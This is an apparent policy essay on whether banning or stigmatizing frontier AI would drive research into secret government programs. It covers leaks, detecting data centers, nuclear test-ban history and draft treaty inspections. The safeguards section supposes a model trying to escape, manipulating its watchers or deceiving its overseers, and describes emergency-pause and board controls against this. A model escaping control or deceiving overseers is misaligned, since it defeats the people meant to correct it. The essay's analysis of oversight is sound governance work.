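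Gross's results are more informative about people outside a secret program than about those inside. A cleared engineer working on radar could still learn about a secret radar invention through government channels, while an engineer at an ordinary company could not. The staff of a classified AI program would have a similar advantage, because they could read everything outsiders published without publishing their own work. But if stigma ended open research on frontier AI, the program would lose this advantage and have to make nearly every discovery itself.

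Compartments inside a program slow the work further, an effect Gross did not measure. Szilard thought they had delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months, which is probably an overestimate. They may slow AI researchers more than they slowed physicists, because a change in one part of training can affect the whole model, and someone who knows only one part may not see why the model failed.

### Would researchers refuse to join?

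In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military projects, such as logistics software. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals at about the same time and found that most had positive or neutral views of working with the Pentagon.

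Neither survey included a question about superintelligence, and both were done before ChatGPT made AI a public controversy. But they suggest that AI researchers are not generally averse to the military. Many would want to know what a project was for, and a recruiter for a classified program might not be allowed to tell them.

Recent statements and actions by AI company staff give mixed evidence about whether they would join a secret program. In February 2026, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. When OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, its head of robotics resigned, but most of her colleagues stayed. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter in July asking the government to support international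 tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. People who signed that letter might refuse to join a secret program, or they might trust it more than their current employer.

A secret program would not need most AI researchers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the researchers who matter to frontier development plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If there are 5,000, nine in ten refuse to join, and half of the rest can't get a clearance, 250 remain. OpenAI had about 770 employees when GPT-4 was its best model, so 250 experts with enough chips could do serious work, though probably not at the pace of today's companies.

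A ban that applied to governments could have a much larger effect. In what he calls a speculative estimate, Scher expects that an international agreement criminalizing some AI research, along with the resulting stigma, would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If private work stopped completely and a tenth of the original amount reappeared in classified programs because of the ban, the displacement share would be 0.1, and the classified work would have to be ten times as dangerous for the ban to backfire. But Scher assumes that the signatories would also ban their own governments from doing the work. An American law with a national security exemption would let the government hire everyone the ban put out of work.

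### Starting with a working laboratory

Most of this evidence concerns a government that builds its own program. A government that took over Anthropic or OpenAI would start with trained models, working code, data centers and a staff who knew how to use them. GAO's findings suggest that this head start would save time. The F-15EX fighter, which entered the Pentagon's fast route with proven technology, reached full production within five years.

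Emergency programs can also skip normal procurement. The Manhattan Project took about three years. In May 2020 the government launched Operation Warp Speed to pay drug companies to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines, and regulators authorized the first two that December. The companies already had laboratories, so the government didn't build one. A president who treated AI as an emergency could contract with companies in the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act might let officials reserve the necessary chips, though lawyers dispute this.

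Classified programs have a mixed record. GAO's cost totals leave them out, and its averages omit programs with secret delivery dates, so outsiders have to rely on famous examples. Lockheed received the contract to develop the F-117 stealth fighter in 1978, and the plane was in service by 1983. Northrop began work on the B-2 stealth bomber in 1981, also in secret, but the Air Force did not declare it ready for combat until 1997. The Navy's A-12 attack plane never flew, and secrecy had helped keep its problems from people who could have acted sooner. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress the A-12 was on course, and within weeks its builders admitted it was late and over budget.

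How quickly stigma works would matter too. If the companies lost researchers and money over some years, as Geoffrey Miller expects, then by the time one was ready to sell itself to the Pentagon, the best researchers might be in other careers and the chips out of date. A state that wanted those researchers and up-to-date chips would have to act earlier, while the company could still attract private money.

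### When AI does the research

Automation may weaken the argument about staff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it does the main part of the work under human supervision. The company used its own models to rate the work, and the figure does not mean that it could do the same work with a quarter fewer researchers. Some of the work Claude leads may be easy, and a supervisor may need years of experience to notice Claude's mistakes.

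But if the trend continues, a program could do more with the few people willing to join. Miller expects shame to drive researchers away. Shame wouldn't deter an AI model, though its developer may have trained it to refuse some tasks. Salary and citizenship requirements wouldn't apply to a model either. An agency that obtained a capable model could therefore avoid several of the limits that slow a government program.

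Automating research would make a state program depend less on people, who can refuse to join a disgraced profession, and more on chips, which a government can buy or requisition. *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for a slowdown agreed by the United States and China, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make a period of rapid AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. A stigma that worked mainly by driving researchers away would therefore have much less effect on a state program.

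### Finding the building

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale AI training is easier to detect than most research because it needs so much equipment. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips would draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Someone has to build the site, connect the power and deliver the chips, which only a few companies can make.

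Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly find a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it. A concealed facility ten times as large might escape notice, though hiding it would be difficult. They also cite figures showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have been traced to their owners. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Their estimate for unconcealed sites relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

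Small-scale research leaves much less to find. Scher reports an estimate that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop around half of the new techniques in two well-known AI models. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually need a lot of chips to reach the frontier.

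The AI Futures Project also estimates that if China started preparing a year before a slowdown agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's members disagreed about secret projects, and it still considers this estimate very uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox write in their account of the plan that a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones.

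A project with 1% of the world's compute would be slow. If every tenfold cut in compute slowed progress sixfold, it would take 36 years to do what a project with all the compute could do in one. Across the group's range of estimates, it would take about 12 to 64 years. These numbers are rough, but they show why inspections matter even if they miss a small project.

These estimates are of little use for judging an American program under a national security exemption, because they concern a state hiding from foreign inspectors who have the right to look. An American agency would not have to hide chips from its own government, and without an international agreement it would not have to admit any inspectors. It could use as much compute as it could pay for. None of these studies estimates how likely the American public would be to discover such a program.

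### The people who know

People also leak secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Grimes used three exposed scandals, including the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, to estimate that each person who knows a secret has at least a four-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given year. At that rate, a program with 125,000 people, about the Manhattan Project's peak, would have a 39% chance of exposure every year. A program with 1,000 people would have a 4% chance over ten years.

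Grimes deliberately chose a leak rate that favored the people keeping the secret, and three cases are too few for a precise estimate. His model also treats a cook and a chief scientist as equally likely to talk. If many of a program's staff considered what they were building a threat to humanity, it would probably leak much faster. But the number of people involved clearly matters, so automation could make a program easier to keep secret as well as faster. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know enough to blow the whistle.

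Outsiders could still notice who was missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on fission had stopped appearing. The leading AI researchers are a small community who follow one another's work and gossip about job offers. If 200 of them stopped publishing and moved to the same part of Virginia, their former colleagues would suspect a secret program, though their suspicions might be vague because frontier developers already keep much of their research to themselves.

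### A known program with secret contents

An agency can keep the important details of a program secret even when the public knows the program exists. The public knows that Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but very few people know the designs. Satellite images can show a huge data center, but not whether its computers are serving customers or training a secret model.

A program whose existence is supposed to be secret often becomes widely known before the government acknowledges it. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began work in 1961 and was named in newspapers in the 1970s, but the government did not admit it existed until 1992. The public also guessed that the United States had a stealth fighter, but got nearly everything else about it wrong. In 1986 the toy company Testors sold a plastic kit of the supposed aircraft, which looked nothing like the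 F-117 that the Air Force acknowledged two years later.

A secret superintelligence program would probably follow this pattern. Its cost, its electricity use and the absence of the researchers it hired would be hard to conceal for long, at least if it tried to match the private frontier of 2026. Reporters might learn that the program existed, and where it was, without learning how capable its best model had become or whether it had ever escaped its operators' control. Outside experts would need those details to warn anyone of a specific danger.

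Foreign spies might be more likely than reporters to uncover a secret program. AI companies' secrets already leak through hacking and employees who change jobs, according to AI Frontiers, which argues that if a country developed AI at full speed, its rival would soon get its secrets. A classified network would close some of these routes. But TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes how the Gladstone investigators heard of at least one AI data center, owned by a leading American company, where attackers had already stolen intellectual property. Officials would also have to choose which outsiders to guard against most. The Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping spies, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

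## Is a government program easier to restrain than private companies?

A government can stop its own program more easily than it can stop a group of competing companies, but outsiders will usually find the government program harder to stop than the companies. People who fear secret programs tend to assume that the work can't be stopped once an agency has it, while those who don't tend to assume that a president could simply end it. Governments have tried to restrain their own dangerous programs before, and the most instructive example is when they stopped testing nuclear weapons.

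### One order instead of several boards

A voluntary halt to private development needs several company boards to agree, and each company's investors will lose money if a rival carries on. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing down, but that companies had to make safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, quotes this passage to criticize it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single government project could set one list of conditions for stopping without having to account for domestic competitors.

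A government program also has no shareholders, and its staff work for people who can give orders. The legislature can refuse to pay for it. In September 1985 the US Air Force destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from a fighter. Congress soon barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from its own, and the Air Force gave up the weapon in 1988. Lawmakers could do this because they knew about the missile. They could hardly have stopped the Manhattan Project in 1943, when almost none of them knew they were paying for it.

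States can also sign treaties, which companies can't, but a government can bind an industry to a treaty without owning it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives two American examples. Congress passed a law in 1998 that made private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also amended the Clean Air Act to enforce the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The US government would have to sign a treaty on AI, but the laboratories could remain private.

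### Three years without a test

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded more than 200 nuclear devices, most of them in the open air. Fallout was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and thousands of scientists had signed a petition against testing. The three governments agreed to begin negotiating a test ban in Geneva on 31 October, and President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once the talks began.

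The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to finish their nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium began. The United States exploded 77 devices that year, far more than in any earlier year. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too. For the next 34 months, none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon. Their leaders had halted work that employed many thousands of people, without a treaty or inspectors. A dozen competing bomb companies probably would not have done the same.

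The American halt was not quite complete. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 very small experiments with real bomb material, each releasing no more nuclear energy than a few pounds of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower had approved them on the advice that they did not count as weapons tests. The scientists had a good reason for the work, since they wanted to know whether some bombs might go off in an accident, but Soviet negotiators had no way of checking that reason. The laboratory published an account of the experiments in 1987.

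The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, with two days' notice at most. It tested 59 devices by the end of the year, including the largest bomb ever exploded. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union broke no formal promise, because Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed its tests. President Kennedy said the following March that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

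A pause in a government AI program could end in much the same way. Both nuclear governments had kept their laboratories open and their scientists employed, so the order to stop was easy to reverse. A state can also afford to keep a paused AI team together for years, while a company that stopped training models would lose staff and customers within months and have trouble starting again.

### The tests went underground

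The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Scientists could detect an explosion in the open air from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so each side wanted some right to visit suspicious sites. The Americans had come down to seven inspections a year but the Soviets would accept no more than three, so the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests.

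By the usual counts, the three countries then exploded roughly 1,200 more devices underground, about twice as many as they had tested in all the years before the treaty. This was partly because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continue vigorously, and Kennedy, to win ratification, had promised the Senate that it would. The United States kept testing until 1992. A year later the Energy Department admitted that it had carried out 204 unannounced underground tests.

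The treaty was still worth having. The three signatories stopped testing in the air, and although France and China continued for years, fallout declined. Most of the public had been condemning fallout, so once people had less reason to worry about their children's milk, the arms race continued out of sight with less protest.

This is the most useful precedent for anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence. The governments restrained only the part of the program that outsiders could both see and object to. A campaign aimed mainly at greedy companies would likewise leave a government free to continue in a classified laboratory. The comparison is limited, though, because each underground test carried a small risk to the rest of the world, whereas a single hidden superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

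### How a national project looks from Beijing

A program that Washington can control may still frighten other governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons if they hoped to keep the war limited.

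Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rivals might not realize what superintelligence can do, which contradicts the starting assumption. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might believe they can win the race themselves, in which case the United States can't be confident of winning it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

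Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar view of a national project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would notice a huge guarded facility and try to stop the project before it succeeded. They expect rivals to start with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training runs and, if nothing else works, strike data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope it will deter any state from rushing to build superintelligence.

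Foreign governments might be able to restrain a secret program that Congress and the public could not, by threatening to sabotage or attack it. But this deterrence works only if rivals can tell how close the program is to superintelligence. If Chinese intelligence overestimated an American project, China might attack one that was years from success, and if it underestimated the project, it might not act at all. Sabotage could also damage the systems that keep a dangerous model contained.

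These arguments apply to private projects too. If OpenAI were close to building a machine that could disarm China, Chinese generals would be alarmed even though OpenAI is a company. A national project is more alarming mainly because it removes doubt about who will control the result. Some advocates add to the alarm by saying how they want the technology to be used. Katzke and Futerman, for example, quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

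### When would a state hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that Bostrom sees. In a trust dilemma, both sides do best by holding back, and each races only because it expects the other to. They think this because even the winner of the race would risk war, losing control of the superintelligence, and the collapse of its own democracy.

A small example shows how much depends on what officials expect to win. Each number is an invented value of an outcome to one government.

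| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 2 |

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one third. Suppose officials believe they could control a superintelligence, which raises the value of racing alone from 6 to 12. Racing is then worth 10*p* + 2, which is always more than 10*p*, so the government will race however much it trusts its rival.

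Inspections help in the first case because they raise *p*. In the second, they help only if they come with penalties large enough to change the values in the table. Classification, by contrast, lowers a rival's estimate of *p*, even if the government hiding its work is holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but officials would first have to see their interests that way.

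### Power with no competitor

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argues tentatively against merging the West's AI developers. A merger would end the race between American companies, but it might speed up the race with China by making the contest more openly national. It might make theft harder by reducing the number of targets, or more tempting by putting everything in one place. Hadshar's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power in a sole developer, backed by an army, with no rivals to expose its failings or compete for its staff and customers.

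Katzke and Futerman, like Daniel Kokotajlo, fear that the people in charge of a superintelligence could dominate their own country. They add that a race would require those people to build it quickly and in secret. A president might well be able to restrain such a program, but everyone else would then need a way to restrain the president.

Private development could also concentrate control. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, one to ten people, probably at a company, would control the first superintelligence. For the public, a company has the advantage of starting without soldiers or the power to classify its mistakes. But if its superintelligence worked, the company might soon be able to resist outside control without either.

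Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) compares several ways to organize AGI development, including a national program like the Manhattan Project and international bodies modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the satellite consortium. He is more sympathetic to a corporate model in which people and governments around the world can buy shares in the leading developers, while the host government regulates those companies. Foreign shareholders would stand to lose money if their governments sabotaged the company, and existing company law would protect them. Anthropic's stock sale in November was a small step in this direction, although its founders kept a majority of the votes. Shares would be less reassuring in a crisis, because a government that felt threatened could take over the company whatever its shareholders had been promised.

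A government program may also continue after the original reason for it is gone, as the Manhattan Project did after Germany dropped out of the race for the bomb. Companies drift from their founding purposes too, but they eventually run out of money if nobody wants to pay them. A classified program can continue as long as it stays in the budget, and the officials who can best judge whether it is still necessary often depend on it for their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate office track China's progress, so that the people building the system could not exaggerate the competition.

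### Which safeguards survive classification?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards meant to make a centralized government project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize development. The table describes each safeguard, with a judgment in the last column on how well it would work inside a classified program.

| Safeguard | How it would work | In a classified program |
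|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities at once and can challenge decisions anonymously | Works inside, with uncertain legal protection |
| Emergency pauses | Any technician can halt training, and longer halts need senior approval | Works |
| Independent board | Civilian experts approve each major step, with legal power from Congress | Works if members get clearances and keep their jobs |
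| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Works inside, but the public sees little |
| Crisis planning | A separate office follows rivals and plans for threats, theft and coups | Works, perhaps better than in a company |
| Verification research | A laboratory develops ways to check an AI treaty | Works, and can stay mostly unclassified |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI researchers get | Hard for outsiders to check |

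The emergency pause is the most practical of these. A junior technician who saw a model trying to escape could have a designated colleague stop its training. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A justification would go to the audit and risk teams within an hour and to the board within several more. The president could also order a halt through the same colleague, since the data center would have no outside connection for a remote shutdown. None of these steps requires the public to know that the project exists.

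Warnings could travel quickly too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. For less urgent disagreements, she recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of giving a technical objection to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

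Legal protection for people who use these dissent channels is weaker. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers them. The law for contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving everyone may be unable to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

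The board would be the most important safeguard and the easiest to undermine. The technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step was acceptably safe) before training began, between its two main stages, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The existing safety board for nuclear weapons plants has no such power. But a president who wanted to beat China could appoint members who supported the race, or try to dismiss members who doubted it, as inspectors general have been dismissed. If both the board's votes and its reasons were secret, few people would find out that it had changed its standards.

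Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a sound safety case for a system much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to stop, perhaps for a long time. Whether officials accepted that would be a fair test of how serious they are about safety, but a government that had started the project to win a race would be under great pressure to break the rules.

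### Binding the government too

People who want to prohibit superintelligence respond that governments should be forbidden to build it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they want treaties "under which governments can't build superintelligence, either" in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, take the same position on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. They want a ban on anyone building superintelligence, with states verifying one another's compliance. They support a country banning superintelligence on its own, since they think no country benefits from a machine it can't control. But they oppose a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, which Senator Sanders supports, because data centers and ordinary AI also have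 military and economic value. They think limits on those should take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to give up these advantages before others do.

This distinction makes the position easier for a defense ministry to accept, but it also means a military could keep improving systems just short of superintelligence, and nobody knows exactly where that line is. ControlAI's complaints about the companies also point toward secrecy. Leahy and Alfour object that AI companies publish key techniques and do not require their staff to hold security clearances, and they say nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish the details of the F-35. A government that followed this advice without adopting the ban would be partway to a classified program.

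The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with the uncertain line by banning work well before it. Each state that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Since nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the computing operations that go into training:

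- Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, as would further training of existing models above 10²³.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the site.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the House version of the Sanders bill, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a well-known model in 2024. States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were being used for. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three every year.

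Sixteen chips is a sensible limit. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the legal limit of 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues are unsure whether investigators could find a hidden site with 1,000 chips, which at the same efficiency would pass that limit in about 12 days. That would not be enough to make a superintelligence, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take the same site more than three years. The danger from a small military site would come mostly from better methods, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

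The treaty would also try to keep researchers from moving into secret work. Scher and colleagues expect measures that push dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms" to have a real effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying AI researchers to do something else would cost little compared with what the companies spend, and would reduce the displacement share by competing with the agency's offer.

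### The military data center

The draft treaty is less strict about facilities that are sensitive for national security. It allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" there and relies more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and that this concession would make the treaty easier to accept. The agencies would still have to show that they were not training forbidden models.

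If China suspected an undeclared American site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place the other side has not offered to show. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but the treaty's executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. Both would also have to agree before the council could find that one of them had broken the treaty.

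Scher and colleagues would have each power keep its own spies and satellites in addition to the council. States would also have to protect anyone who exposed a violation, offer them asylum and treat secrecy agreements as void. An American engineer could then tell Chinese officials about a secret Pentagon training run and move to China, protected from prosecution at least on paper. Getting the Senate to accept this would be extraordinarily hard. If these measures failed, the treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, which is close to the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

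Scher and colleagues still name covert projects by member states as one of the two main threats to the agreement, along with countries that never join. They think large secret state facilities for AI probably did not exist when they wrote in 2025, but that governments might build them as they realized how superintelligence could affect their power. This gives campaigners a reason to want an agreement early, before there is a classified program to find.

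### Inspectors in chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best evidence that states will let foreigners inspect their military sites. It bans chemical weapons for everyone, including armies, and its members had to declare their stockpiles and factories. They declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. International inspectors have watched governments destroy more than 70,000 tons of chemical agents, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no comparable record of verified destruction.

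The convention's rule for challenge inspections is also tougher than the draft AI treaty's. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The inspected state can conceal equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The draft AI treaty's challenge inspections are modeled on the convention's, but they go ahead only if nobody on the council objects.

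No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may fear retaliation or not want to reveal how they learned of a suspicious site. The American law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even if the convention requires it. Routine inspections covered only what states chose to declare. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

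AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons in one respect. A chemical weapon leaves traces that a laboratory can identify, but a chip used for a month to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to watch the chips in use. A military would be especially reluctant to allow that, because the same chips might be in use for analyzing satellite pictures or planning operations.

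### Would great powers let inspectors in?

The Internet Governance Project thinks a pause among the leading AI powers would not work, because they would not trust one another enough to stop, would not let rivals inspect their most advanced software and hardware, and would each gain by cheating. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, it argues, the others could not make it stop. The group doubts that the research into better verification that Anthropic has promised would help much, because governments already know roughly what to do and the hard part is getting them to commit. It says an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

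Nuclear history partly supports this. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a handful of inspections a year. But in 1987 they agreed that each could station inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country for 13 years to check vehicles leaving it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The two countries still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The sceptics are wrong if they mean that great powers never accept inspection, but this progress took about 25 years, which is a long time in AI development.

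Governments mostly accepted inspections of weapons they had decided they could do without. Both sides had agreed to scrap the missiles, and most of the chemical stockpiles were old and of doubtful military use. A government that had concluded, as Des Browne has, that no state could control a superintelligence would give up little by letting inspectors look for one. A government whose secret program seemed to be going well would have the most to hide, and its officials would probably be among the last to conclude that a superintelligence was uncontrollable.
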